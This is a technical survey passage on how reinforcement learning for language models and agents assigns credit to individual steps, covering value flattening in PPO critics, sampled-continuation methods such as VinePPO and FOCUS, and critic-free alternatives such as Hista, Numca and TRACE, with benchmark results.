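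Selvakumar (2026), in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, measured how much training RUDDER needed on a version of the watch-repair task in which the reward came 50 steps after the only decision that mattered. RUDDER needed 3,327 attempts on average over 20 runs, and a rival method needed 1,532. The rival method used a statistical test to find which parts of the state the agent's actions controlled, and credited only the decisions that changed those parts. This works when the state is a short list of numbers, but Selvakumar found it impractical for a language agent and instead used a fixed rule, crediting tool calls that changed something.

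RUDDER also shares a weakness with any method that assigns credit using differences between a critic's predictions. If the predictions are nearly equal throughout an episode, a fault known as value flattening, the rewards RUDDER assigns between the first and last steps are close to zero. Most of the correction for a surprising result then comes at the last step, where the original reward was.

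## Why critics give nearly the same value to every step

Value flattening is easy to miss during training. Researchers usually check how well the critic's predictions match final results, and a critic can pass this check by giving easy problems higher values than hard ones, even if it gives every state within an attempt the same value. To detect the flattening, researchers have to run the policy many times from a point partway through an attempt and compare the success rate with the critic's prediction. Four papers have done this, mostly on maths problems, and all found critics whose predictions barely change where an attempt goes right or wrong.

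### Checking predictions against repeated runs

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on competition maths. They estimated the true value after each reasoning step from 256 fresh continuations. They then sampled five possible next steps from the same state and checked whether the critic gave the best one its highest prediction. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, and the critic stayed near that level for most of training, improving only slightly.

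The critic's errors also grew as a solution went on. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that early steps resemble ones the critic has already seen, so it can rely on memory for those, but that later steps vary too much. Yet their critics looked well trained by the usual measure, explained variance, with scores between 0.7 and 0.9. Most steps in these solutions hardly changed the chance of success, so a nearly flat prediction is about right most of the time, but it goes wrong at the few steps where credit matters most.

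*Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces the State Value Estimation Benchmark to measure this problem. The researchers froze a policy with 1.5 billion parameters, trained a critic on the policy's earlier attempts, and tested the critic on about 5,000 partial solutions to about 1,000 maths problems. They computed the reference value for each partial solution from twenty continuations.

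| Estimate | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Average reward of 40 attempts at the problem | 0.164 |
| PPO critic, on data it had not seen | 0.161 |
| PPO critic, on the data it had trained on | 0.152 |

The group average gives the same value to every state in every attempt at a problem, so a useful critic should beat it easily. In most states, the critic's prediction was also very close to the group average. These scores are for a critic trained with $\lambda = 1$. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the error on unseen data was 0.169, slightly higher than the group average's.

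With a larger policy, Chen and colleagues tested critics on the critics' own training data in five areas, including science and programming. The critics beat the group average by only 0.013 to 0.021, and averaging two fresh continuations was more accurate than the critic in all five areas. The reference values add some error to every score. For a state worth 0.5, the success rate over 20 runs is typically off by about 0.09, so even a perfect critic would have an error well above zero. This probably makes the differences between methods look smaller than they are.

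The name "value flattening" comes from Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on maths with PPO and estimated values at 19 points in each of 64 responses, using 128 to 256 continuations per point. The estimated value often jumped between neighbouring points while the critic's prediction hardly changed, and sometimes the prediction moved in the opposite direction. During training, the critic got better at distinguishing responses that passed from those that failed, while its predictions varied less within each response.

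Li and colleagues found the same pattern in FrozenLake, a simple game in which an agent with partly random moves crosses a grid to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The value of a square is the probability of reaching the goal from it. As they enlarged the grid, the critic's map of values became smoother and less accurate. They kept the training settings fixed, so the critic probably had less training data for each square in the larger grids. The experiment shows that flattening doesn't require a language model, but it can't separate the effect of grid size from that of having less data per square.

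*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the value flattening paper, checked only whether the critic's prediction moved in the same direction as the measured value. In one response, the model correctly found that $\sin^2 x = 0$ and then claimed that $x = 0$ was the only solution. The measured value fell by 0.992, while the critic's prediction rose by 0.036. Over a larger set of responses, the prediction moved in the right direction 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last. Random guessing would give 50%. Some measured changes were small enough to be noise, which pulls any critic's score towards 50% but doesn't explain a score below it.

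### What a flat critic costs

With $\lambda = 1$, the advantage of action $t$ is $R - v_t$, where $v_t$ is the critic's prediction before the action. The difference between two neighbouring advantages is then

$$\hat{A}_t - \hat{A}_{t+1} = v_{t+1} - v_t$$

If the critic predicts the same value at every step, every action gets the same credit, as it does under GRPO. The critic then serves the same purpose as a group average but uses much more memory. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimate that a 7-billion-parameter critic and its optimiser need 112 gigabytes. If the prediction rises when it should fall, or falls when it should rise, the worse of two neighbouring actions can get more credit than the better one.

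When $\lambda = 1$, a nearly flat critic makes the policy gradient noisier but leaves it correct on average, because the critic serves only as a baseline. For a state with true value $q$ and prediction $v$, the average squared advantage is $q(1-q) + (v-q)^2$. If $q$ is 0.9, this is 0.09 when the critic is right and 0.25 when it predicts 0.5, nearly three times as much. Lower values of $\lambda$ also add bias. At $\lambda = 0$, a completely flat critic would give zero credit to every action except the last.

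### One target for every state

Monte Carlo targets give every state in an attempt the same number, $R$, and Li and colleagues trace part of the flattening to this. Let $\bar{v}$ be the critic's mean prediction over the states of one attempt. Each error splits into two parts, $v_t - R = (v_t - \bar{v}) + (\bar{v} - R)$. Squaring this gives two squares and a cross term, $2(\bar{v} - R)(v_t - \bar{v})$. The cross term averages to zero because deviations from a mean always sum to zero, which leaves

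$$\text{average of }\left(v_t - R\right)^2 \;=\; \left(\bar{v} - R\right)^2 \;+\; \text{average of }\left(v_t - \bar{v}\right)^2$$

The first term measures how far the average prediction is from the result. The second is the variance of the predictions within the attempt, so the loss penalises any change in the critic's prediction.

Suppose a passing attempt has three states with true values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and the critic predicts them exactly. The mean is 0.5, so the first term is $(0.5 - 1)^2 = 0.25$. The variance is $(0.09 + 0.01 + 0.16)/3$, or about 0.087, and the total loss is 0.337. A critic that wrongly predicted 0.5 at all three states would have a lower loss of 0.25.

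However, the critic learns from many attempts, and over those attempts the penalty is offset by lower error elsewhere. Averaged over all outcomes, squared error is still smallest when each prediction equals the state's true value, as *TPPO* also proves in an appendix.

A small example shows how the two results fit together. Suppose every attempt at a problem starts from a state with value 0.5, and then half the attempts reach a state with value 0.9 and the other half a state with value 0.1. A critic that predicts 0.5 everywhere has no variance penalty, and its average loss is 0.25. An accurate critic has a variance penalty of 0.04, but its mean prediction is higher for the attempts that are likely to pass and lower for the others, which reduces the first term of the decomposition from 0.25 to 0.13. Its total loss is therefore 0.17, lower than the constant critic's.

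With unlimited data and a separate adjustable value for every state, the shared target would not flatten the critic's values. The flattening must come from the ways real training differs from this ideal: attempts are limited, all states share the same parameters, and the optimiser takes a finite number of imperfect steps. A critic that predicts in a single pass may also lack the computation to work out what the policy will do next.

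### Near-copies in the training data

Successive states in a language model's response differ by one token, so a response of 5,000 tokens gives the critic 5,000 nearly identical inputs with the same target. In the critic's last layer, the prediction is a weighted sum $w^\top h_t$, where $h_t$ is the network's internal summary of state $t$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights $w$ is

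$$g_t = 2(v_t - R)\,h_t$$

If two states have similar summaries and both predictions are too low, their gradients point in almost the same direction. For summaries of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.99, a gradient update to $w$ from one state that raises its prediction by 0.1 also raises the other state's prediction by 0.099. Thousands of such updates add up to a large shift in the predictions across the whole response, upward if it passed and downward if it failed.

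To learn that one token ruined a solution, the critic has to detect the small change that token makes in the summary. In the critic that Li and colleagues trained, gradients from tokens in the same response stayed closely aligned throughout training, though less so for tokens farther apart. These measurements fit the explanation, but they don't prove that aligned gradients flattened the values.

When every state in an attempt has the same target, a critic can also reduce its training loss by memorising, that is, by recognising the attempt and predicting its known result at every state. Its predictions are then flat across the attempt, even if the true values vary. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes this problem in AlphaGo's value network, which was first trained on every position from complete human games. Neighbouring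 positions differed by a single stone and shared the game's result, and the network memorised the results. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones.

The AlphaGo team then had the program play against itself and built a set of 30 million positions, each from a different game. Training error was now 0.226 and test error 0.234. The drop in test error may not be due entirely to the sampling, because the games also changed from human play to self-play. The gap between training and test error, which shrank from 0.18 to 0.008, is better evidence that the sampling helped. The resulting network came close to the accuracy of playing out games with AlphaGo's strong policy, using 15,000 times less computation. Final results can therefore train a very good critic if they come from enough separate games.

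### Training the critic on three states per response

A language agent that takes dozens of actions in each attempt cannot practically make thirty million separate attempts. As a compromise, Li and colleagues propose sparse proximal policy optimisation (SP3O), which trains the critic at only three states in each response, at 30%, 60% and 90% of its length. Responses of 6,144 tokens or more get a fourth state at 95%. The target at each of these states is still the final result. The critic still predicts a value at every token, and PPO still uses those predictions to update the policy.

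In Li and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model, SP3O reduced the squared error of the critic's values within a response by 36% at the 30% mark, 11% at the 60% mark and 21% at the 90% mark. SP3O trains the critic at those positions, so the figures don't show how much it improves between them. In individual examples covering the whole response, the predictions follow the jumps more closely, but Li and colleagues selected the examples. The two critics were also tested against different values, because each was compared with values measured from its own policy and the policies had diverged during training. As training went on, the SP3O critic's predictions varied more within responses, and it got better at telling passing responses from failing ones.

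The policies improved too. The table shows average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks and on six benchmarks of other kinds of reasoning.

| Model and test | PPO | GRPO | SP3O |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, maths | 37.6% | 39.3% | 45.6% |
| 4 billion parameters, other | 52.0% | 56.4% | 59.3% |
| 8 billion parameters, maths | 48.5% | 47.9% | 50.5% |
| 8 billion parameters, other | 64.4% | 64.9% | 66.4% |

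SP3O outperformed PPO on maths by 8 points with the smaller model but only 2 with the larger one. On Minerva, one of the seven maths benchmarks, the larger model did slightly worse with SP3O than with PPO.

It is less clear why SP3O works. Training the critic on three states doesn't remove the variance penalty, which was 0.087 in the worked example with three predictions. Only training on a single state per attempt, as in AlphaGo's second data set, removes it. The evidence on redundancy is mixed. Training on 3, 4 or 8 states gave better rewards than training on 16 or 64, where performance fell back towards that of ordinary PPO, as one would expect if near-copies cause the problem. But three states chosen at random gave 36.6% on maths, a little worse than PPO's 37.6%, while fixed positions at 20%, 50% and 80% gave 44.7%. Three random points in a long response are usually hundreds of tokens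 apart, so they should also avoid most of the redundancy.

Training the critic on the end of the response probably matters separately. Without the extra state at 95% of the response, accuracy fell from 45.6% to 44.1%, and the rate of repetitive output rose from 1.1% to 18.3%. A critic that never trains on the last part of long responses may not learn that a model stuck in a loop will fail. Placing states at random would sometimes leave out the last part too.

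### Predicting changes instead of levels

TPPO (Tracking-Value PPO) keeps the loss at every token but changes what the critic outputs. An ordinary critic predicts each value from scratch, so after a mistake it has to output a lower number at every later token. TPPO's critic instead outputs the change in value at each token, and a running total of these changes gives the value.

The changes add up neatly if one measures value in log-odds, $\mathrm{logit}(V) = \log\frac{V}{1-V}$. When the reward is 0 or 1, Bayes' rule gives

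$$\mathrm{logit}\,V(s_{t+1}) - \mathrm{logit}\,V(s_t) = \log\frac{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{pass})}{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{fail})}$$

An action raises the value if it is more common in attempts that pass than in attempts that fail. In the earlier bug-fixing example, the value was 0.6, and the agent had an 80% chance of writing a test, after which it succeeded 70% of the time. The test therefore appears in $0.8 \times 0.7 / 0.6$, or 93%, of passing attempts and $0.8 \times 0.3 / 0.4$, or 60%, of failing ones. The log of the ratio of these two frequencies is 0.44, and adding it to the log-odds of 0.6 gives the log-odds of 0.7.

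TPPO's critic doesn't calculate these ratios. It outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far, and converts the total to a probability:

$$\hat{V}_t = \sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{t} f(s_i)\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns log-odds back into a probability. Training compares every $\hat{V}_t$ with the final result, using cross-entropy instead of squared error. The output at token $i$ affects every prediction from $i$ onwards, so its gradient is the sum of the errors from $i$ to the end of the response. Tokens in the same response therefore get different training signals, even though they share a target.

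To test the critic alone, Wang and colleagues froze an 8-billion-parameter policy and trained three critics on it. The table shows how often each critic's predictions moved in the right direction, first for all measured changes and then for only those larger than their estimated standard error.

| Critic | All changes | Larger changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, squared error | 50.5% | 51.2% |
| Ordinary, cross-entropy | 50.7% | 51.1% |
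| TPPO, cross-entropy | 52.7% | 53.9% |

The improvement is real but small, and a critic that is right 54% of the time still misses most of what happens within a response. The policy improved much more. Average maths accuracy rose from 34.6% with PPO to 41.6% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 37.5% to 45.9% for an 8-billion-parameter model. On five coding benchmarks, a 9-billion-parameter model scored an average of 7 points higher than it did with PPO. The largest gain was 15.5 points on LiveCodeBench, where training with PPO had made the model worse.

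Slightly better tracking may help a lot over thousands of tokens, but other parts of the change probably helped too. TPPO's predictions always lie between 0 and 1, and Qi and colleagues had already found that this alone stabilizes training. Wang and colleagues report that, later in training, TPPO's advantages had the right sign 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's. Much of that improvement could come from the bounded output, because with $\lambda = 1$ and a reward of 0 or 1, any prediction strictly between 0 and 1 gives a passing attempt positive advantages and a failing one negative advantages. In a separate comparison, an ordinary critic with bounded outputs and cross-entropy did better than plain PPO but not as well as TPPO, so the running total seems to add something. TPPO also depends on the loss, since its performance deteriorated early in training with squared error.

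### Where an agent's critic changes its prediction

All of these measurements come from models writing one continuous answer. An agent works in turns, and after each command it receives new information, such as a test result or a web page. Its chance of success probably changes most when that information arrives.

*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined a critic's predictions in 2,048 attempts by a 4-billion-parameter search agent, all from one training run. In the median attempt, differences between the turns' average predictions accounted for 89.5% of the variance, and differences within turns accounted for the rest. The predictions therefore varied across an attempt but stayed fairly steady while the agent wrote a single command.

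The predictions did not necessarily jump when new information arrived, since the steps from the last token of one turn to the first token of the next accounted for only 9.2% of the total squared change between neighbouring tokens. Most of the total came from small fluctuations across the many tokens within each turn, which shift the turn's average much less. The paper also has no repeated runs to compare the predictions with, so the critic may have changed its predictions at the wrong turns or by the wrong amounts.

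The method calculates credit at both scales. It first computes an advantage for the whole turn, $A^{\text{turn}}$, and then adjusts each token's share:

$$A_i = A^{\text{turn}} + \beta\left(A_i^{\text{intra}} - \bar{A}^{\text{intra}}\right)$$

Here $A_i^{\text{intra}}$ is a GAE estimate for token $i$ that uses only the TD errors within its turn, and $\bar{A}^{\text{intra}}$ is its average over the turn. We subtract the average so that the adjustment only redistributes credit within the turn. The parameter $\beta$ sets the size of the adjustment.

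On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult search questions, ordinary PPO scored 40.9%. The new method scored 41.8% with $\beta = 0$, which gives every token in a turn the same credit, and 48.1% with $\beta = 1$. Each setting had only one training run, but most of the gain came from the small differences within turns, so a critic that got only the turn averages right would probably miss useful credit.

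## Estimating values by sampling extra continuations

Researchers can replace the critic during training with the same repeated runs they use to check critics. They then estimate a state's value by averaging the results of several runs from that state, rather than predicting it.

If the true chance of success is $p$ and the program averages $K$ runs, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}$$

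In the bug-fixing example, the state before action 21 had a value of 0.6, so an estimate from nine runs would typically be off by about 0.16. An action's advantage is estimated as the difference between two such estimates, so it includes the errors of both. With nine runs from each state, the rewrite of the unrelated module has an advantage of −0.4 with a standard error of 0.21, which is just large enough to notice. The useful test has an advantage of +0.1 with a standard error of 0.22, which would be too small to distinguish from noise. Cutting that error to 0.05 would take 180 runs from each state.

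Even with only nine runs per state, valuing 10 states takes 90 continuations for every attempt. Continuations from later states are shorter, but if the states are five actions apart in a 50-action attempt, beginning with the initial state, the continuations total 2,475 actions. The same computation could produce about 50 whole attempts.

### VinePPO

An early, clear use of this idea in training language models is VinePPO, in which Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced PPO's critic with sampled continuations. VinePPO splits each solution into reasoning steps, mostly at line breaks and punctuation. At each boundary, it samples $K$ continuations (nine by default) from the current policy, given the problem and the partial solution. The average of their rewards estimates the value of that state. A step's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it, and every token in the step gets the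 same advantage. The policy never trains on the continuations, and the rest of PPO is unchanged.

Sampled values are correct on average, so this $\lambda = 0$ estimate gives an unbiased gradient even with $K = 1$, though a very noisy one. A critic's errors would bias the estimate.

In one problem, the model is given $f(x) = 2x - 3$ and $g(f(x)) = 5 - 4x$ and has to find $g(4)$. It sets out to calculate $f(4)$, when it should solve $f(x) = 4$. VinePPO gives that step an advantage of −0.6 and the steps around it 0. In another problem, the model has to add 2 to a fraction. It correctly rewrites 2 as $14/7$, which gets an advantage of −0.3, then combines the two fractions, which gets +0.4, though Kazemnejad and colleagues see nothing especially wrong or insightful in either step. If these numbers came from the default nine runs, sampling noise could explain much of both.

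The extra sampling slowed training less than the number of runs suggests, because generating text takes less time than learning from it. VinePPO's average training step took 583 seconds with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 312 for PPO, and 380 seconds with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, compared with 80. But VinePPO needed far fewer steps, and matched PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time with the larger model and one-third with the smaller. Raising $K$ from 1 to 3 and then to 9 improved the smaller model's accuracy each time and also made training faster overall. These results are for maths answers of at most 1,024 tokens. An agent's continuations are much longer, and generating each one includes waiting for tools to respond.

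### FOCUS: choosing where to sample

Many states need fewer than nine continuations. If the critic predicts 0.9 and the first two continuations pass, a third will probably add little information. *FOCUS* (Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) keeps a trained critic and uses a limited number of continuations to correct it where it seems most wrong.

FOCUS restarts the agent from states just after compaction, the step in which the agent replaces its transcript with notes. Compaction happens whenever the transcript reaches a set length, because a long attempt can outgrow the amount of text a model can read at once. The states form a tree, with the original question at the root and the agent's work between two states as a branch. FOCUS first runs some attempts from the question and a few continuations from the states they reached, and the critic predicts a value for each state. FOCUS then repeatedly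 picks one state and runs the policy from there to the end. Any new states along the way join the tree, and FOCUS may restart from them later. Unlike VinePPO, FOCUS also trains the policy on these continuations.

Once the budget is spent, the program works backwards from the ends of the tree. For a state with $n$ continuations, it computes the average $G$ of what followed, and blends it with the critic's prediction $V$:

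$$\tilde{V} = \frac{\kappa V + nG}{\kappa + n}$$

The constant $\kappa$ sets how many continuations the critic's prediction counts as, and Jiang and colleagues use 1. Suppose the critic predicts 0.7, and two continuations run straight to the end and fail. Then $G = 0$ and the refined value is $(0.7 + 2 \times 0)/3$, or 0.23. If the previous state had a refined value of 0.6, the steps between the two states get an advantage of −0.37, instead of the +0.1 they would get from the critic's prediction alone. The correction might be a mistake, since a state with a true value of 0.7 produces two failures in a row 9% of the time.

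The refined value determines the policy's credit, but the critic trains on $G$, so its target at this state is 0, not 0.23. Mixing the old prediction into the target would only slow the critic's correction.

If a continuation passes through another compaction, $G$ uses the refined value of the state it reached rather than the final result. The targets for earlier states therefore include some of the critic's own predictions, so FOCUS is not unbiased in the way VinePPO is. With one continuation per state, this is the TD($\lambda$) target with $\lambda = n/(\kappa + n) = 0.5$. If the critic predicts 0.95 at every state and the attempt fails, the target is 0 for the last state, 0.475 for the one before it and 0.71 for the one before that. The failure's effect on the targets shrinks quickly at earlier states, as under any low $\lambda$, and only further runs give it more weight.

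The rule for placing the next run uses raw outcomes to avoid this fading. Let $N$ be the number of outcomes observed from a state, $e^2$ the critic's squared error there, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of a single outcome. The expected squared error of the blended estimate is

$$\frac{\kappa^2 e^2 + N\sigma^2}{(\kappa + N)^2}$$

The first term is the critic's error, which matters less as outcomes accumulate, and the second is sampling noise. The rate at which another run would reduce the total is

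$$g = \frac{2\kappa^2 e^2 + (N - \kappa)\sigma^2}{(\kappa + N)^3}$$

Nobody knows $e^2$ or $\sigma^2$, so the program estimates them. It blends the prediction with the average raw outcome to get $\mu$, and takes $\mu(1-\mu)$ as the variance and $(V - \mu)^2 + \mu(1-\mu)/(\kappa + N + 1)$ as the squared error. For the state with a prediction of 0.7 and two failures, $\mu$ is 0.23, the squared error is about 0.26 and the variance about 0.18, which gives $g = 0.026$. The next run goes to the state with the highest $g$. With the same prediction of 0.7, other outcomes give these scores:

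| Outcomes so far | $g$ |
|---|---|
| One failure | 0.050 |
| One pass | 0.016 |
| Two failures | 0.026 |
| One pass, one failure | 0.015 |
| Two passes | 0.008 |
| Three failures | 0.014 |

Surprising failures lead to more runs from a state, but each new run lowers that state's score, so the program soon moves to another. Later runs from a state further down the tree don't count as outcomes for the states above it, because the program chose where to restart. If it kept returning to a state that follows a blunder, counting those failures would make every earlier state look worse than it is.

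### What the extra runs achieved

Jiang and colleagues compared FOCUS with GRPO and VinePPO on BrowseComp-Plus, DeonticBench and LocBench, giving each method the same generation budget per training step. In DeonticBench, an agent applies tax law and airline baggage rules to particular cases. In LocBench, an agent predicts which files in a code repository need changing and is scored on whether all of them are among its top one or top five guesses. The policy had 9 billion parameters except in the last row.

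| Test | GRPO | VinePPO | FOCUS | FOCUS minus GRPO (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 48.2 | 46.6 | 55.4 | +7.2 (2.4 to 12.1) |
| DeonticBench, overall | 52.4 | 49.4 | 56.5 | +4.1 (0.6 to 7.7) |
| Airline baggage | 14.0 | 10.0 | 21.3 | +7.3 (0.7 to 14.0) |
| Tax, numerical answers | 56.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 | −4.0 (−16.0 to 8.0) |
| Tax, yes-or-no answers | 92.8 | 92.0 | 96.4 | +3.6 (0.0 to 7.3) |
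| Hard cases | 28.2 | 24.0 | 26.8 | −1.4 (−8.5 to 5.6) |
| LocBench, top one | 70.1 | 67.8 | 72.4 | +2.3 (−1.2 to 8.1) |
| LocBench, top five | 80.5 | 79.3 | 80.5 | 0.0 (−2.3 to 2.3) |
| DeonticBench, 27-billion model | 74.3 | 74.9 | 76.3 | +2.0 (−1.2 to 5.3) |

The clearest result is the gain on BrowseComp-Plus, 18 more correct answers out of 249. The overall gain on DeonticBench also seems real. On LocBench and with the larger model, the intervals include zero. The intervals come from a paired bootstrap on the test results, so they don't measure how much a second training run might differ. The generation budget also doesn't include the critic, which had its own GPU.

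VinePPO used only one continuation per state in this comparison, which was the weakest setting in Kazemnejad and colleagues' own tests, so the table is weak evidence of how it would perform with nine. The smaller model did worse with VinePPO than with GRPO in every row, so one noisy continuation per state was a poor use of the budget for that model.

The choice of states from which to start the extra runs mattered a good deal. When Jiang and colleagues picked states at random but kept everything else in FOCUS the same, the DeonticBench score fell from 56.5 to 52.7, almost exactly GRPO's. Another rule, which favours states likely to produce both passes and failures, scored 55.9, too close to 56.5 to show whether it is better or worse than FOCUS's own rule. At the start, with $\kappa = 1$ and one outcome per state, this rule and FOCUS's both pick the state whose prediction was furthest from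 the result.

On LocBench, the critic's ranking of states agreed more closely with Monte Carlo values as training went on, although this check used only eight completed attempts. FOCUS has not been compared with ordinary PPO on the agent tasks. The closest test, on BrowseComp-Plus, removed the extra continuations and assigned credit using only the critic, which slowed learning, especially early on.

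### The case for training without a critic

GRPO did fairly well in these comparisons. It uses no second model, every token it generates belongs to an attempt that can train the policy, and it tied with or beat FOCUS in three rows of the table. In a small maths experiment, FOCUS learned faster at first, but after 32 updates GRPO was ahead by one correct answer out of 256. If estimating a state's value takes nine runs, a researcher could reasonably use those runs for nine more attempts at other problems instead.

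Kazemnejad and colleagues argue that the best use of computation depends on how good the policy already is. When training starts from a random policy, more experience helps more than precise updates. A capable language model gains less from more experience, and good problems with checkable answers are scarce, so they prefer to use the computation to make each update more precise. At the same accuracy on the training problems, VinePPO scored higher on new problems than the other methods did.

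Late in training, the GRPO agents, which received uniform credit, also used far fewer tools on all three benchmarks and often submitted right after a compaction. The VinePPO and FOCUS agents kept using their tools. In one tax case, a GRPO agent read that a married person filing separately gets no standard deduction if either spouse itemises. It answered as though one spouse had itemised, although the facts included no such detail, and it used only one of its ten permitted tool calls. Jiang and colleagues suspect that whole-attempt credit rewards such shortcuts whenever they succeed.

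Training without a critic can still assign different credit to different steps. A group of attempts at the same problem already contains evidence about intermediate states, if a program can tell when two attempts have reached similar points.

### Reusing attempts that already exist

Chen and colleagues, who built the State Value Estimation Benchmark, propose two ways to find those points. One of them, Numca, is designed for maths and uses only the numbers written so far. It treats partial solutions with the same numbers as the same state, and estimates that state's value as the average final reward of all the attempts that reached it. If four of 40 attempts contain the numbers 12 and 35 so far, and three of those four pass, the state's value is 0.75. All the tokens leading to the next new number share one estimate. Numca needs only a lookup table, but if only one attempt reaches a state,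 the estimate is just that attempt's own result.

Hista replaces the numbers with the language model's hidden states, its internal summaries of the text. The program compresses these summaries, measures the distance between partial solutions to the same problem, and finds each one's $k$ nearest neighbours. The value is a weighted average of the neighbours' final rewards:

$$V(s) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i/d_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} 1/d_i}$$

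Here $r_i$ is the final reward of neighbour $i$ and $d_i$ is its distance, so closer neighbours get more weight. The table gives the mean absolute error in each area of the benchmark, using 40 attempts per problem. The first column covers maths problems whose solutions introduce many numbers.

| Estimate | Number-heavy maths | Other maths | Science | General | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
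| Group average | 0.175 | 0.208 | 0.215 | 0.202 | 0.157 |
| Numca | 0.132 | 0.194 | 0.217 | 0.200 | 0.154 |
| Hista | 0.142 | 0.145 | 0.173 | 0.157 | 0.119 |
| One fresh continuation | 0.223 | 0.235 | 0.272 | 0.283 | 0.162 |
| Two | 0.133 | 0.160 | 0.188 | 0.139 | 0.113 |
| Three | 0.111 | 0.121 | 0.134 | 0.114 | 0.083 |

Numca works where there are plenty of numbers and adds almost nothing elsewhere. Hista is about as accurate as two fresh continuations, without the compute needed to run them. Three continuations are more accurate than both methods in every area. Forty attempts per problem is more than the 8 or 16 that GRPO often uses, and smaller groups would leave each state with fewer close neighbours.

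The gains in training were smaller than the gains in accuracy. A 1.5-billion-parameter maths model scored 1 to 3 points higher with Numca than with GRPO on five benchmarks, and 1 point lower on a sixth. Chen and colleagues added Hista to three GRPO-like methods, on models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The change in average score ranged from −0.4 to +2.3 points, and most changes were gains of about a point.

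Steps are easier to match when agents return to exactly the same situation, such as the same room or web page. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on a method that groups steps with identical observations and compares the rewards that followed. This gives each step its own advantage, but some groups are small, and two agents in the same room may have very different histories. The paper therefore mixes step credit with whole-attempt credit, and gives the step more weight when the agent's response was unusually improbable for that attempt.

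On simulated household tasks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded 86% of the time with whole-attempt credit alone, 85% with step credit alone and 93% with the best fixed mixture. The mixture whose weights varied from step to step reached 97%. Shuffling those weights among the steps of each attempt lowered success to 89%, so the weights helped only when they were applied to the right steps. Each model was tested at its best checkpoint, which inflates all of these figures. The additional calculation took 0.09 seconds of a training step that lasted about 372 seconds.

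### TRACE: credit from the known answer

During training on search questions, the correct answer is usually available. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses it to credit each tool call without a trained critic or extra continuations. After each call, the method gives a frozen copy of the starting model the transcript so far and computes the average log-probability, $\bar{\ell}_k$, that the copy assigns to the tokens of the correct answer. A useful web page should make the answer easier to predict and so raise this average.

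The remaining gap is $d_k = 0.1 - \bar{\ell}_k$, where the 0.1 keeps it above zero. The credit for the next tool call is the logarithm of the ratio by which it shrinks the gap:

$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

Cutting the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 gives a credit of 0.69, while cutting it from 5.1 to 5.0 gives only 0.02. The credits add up to $\log(d_0/d_T)$, where $T$ is the number of tool calls, so an agent can't raise the total by adding pointless searches.

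A search often returns only a link, and the agent finds the answer when it opens the page. TRACE therefore gives each call a weighted average of its own credit and that of the next two calls, with weights in the ratio 1 to 0.8 to 0.64. For example, if the search's own credit is 0, the credit for opening the page is 0.69, and the next two calls have none, the search receives 0.23 and opening the page receives 0.28. Calls near the end also receive some credit for the final result. The program adds a fifth of this turn credit to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

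On BrowseComp-Plus, TRACE scored 35.6% with a 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 30.0% for GRPO. With a 30-billion-parameter model, TRACE scored 42.6% and GRPO 36.4%. TRACE also outperformed GRPO on three benchmarks that used the live web. Crediting the raw change in log-probability instead of the log-ratio gave 32.4%, so the log-ratio accounted for part of the gain. Looking too far ahead lowered the smaller model's score to 28.9%, below GRPO. Tao and colleagues ran each of these variants only once.

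TRACE does not quite measure a value. The frozen model may assign the answer a high probability based on a page that the agent goes on to ignore, and the call that opened the page still earns credit. The method also needs a short answer known in advance. A bug may have many correct fixes, each spread over several files, so the probability of one particular fix is a poor measure of progress. Tao and colleagues suggest that coding agents might need a signal from running the code instead.

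### Returning to the same state

VinePPO and FOCUS can sample extra continuations only from a state they can restore. Restoring a state is trivial for a maths solution, because the text is the whole state, but this is unusual in other tasks. Kazemnejad and colleagues took the idea for VinePPO from the "vine" version of TRPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm whose creators warned that the vine version required resets to intermediate states. Gym, a standard toolkit for reinforcement learning, resets a task only to its beginning.

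An agent's transcript is only part of its state. If the agent has edited a file, feeding the old transcript back to the model won't undo the edit. Jiang and colleagues therefore restore the task, the workspace and the execution state along with the agent's notes. Their benchmarks make this fairly easy, since the agents mostly search and read fixed collections of documents or code. A coding agent that changes a repository needs a saved copy of its files and running programs at every branching point. Restoring the copy still won't reverse a payment or unsend an email.

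A live user's project usually can't be rerun, because by the time anyone wants a second continuation, the user has read the agent's messages, edited the code and perhaps changed their mind about what they wanted. In a physical scene, someone would have to put every object back in its place before each run. Numca, Hista and observation matching avoid this problem, but they need several attempts at the same task, and TRACE needs the answer, while a real request usually comes with one attempt and no known answer.

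## Giving the critic more reasoning or more information

Sampling extra continuations reduces reliance on a weak critic by running the policy more often. Researchers have also tried to improve the critic itself. An ordinary critic reads a partial solution once and outputs a number, without intermediate reasoning or other solutions for comparison. Of two methods from 2026, GenAC has the critic write out its reasoning before it gives a score, and πPPO gives the critic other attempts at the same problem.

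### A critic that reasons before it scores

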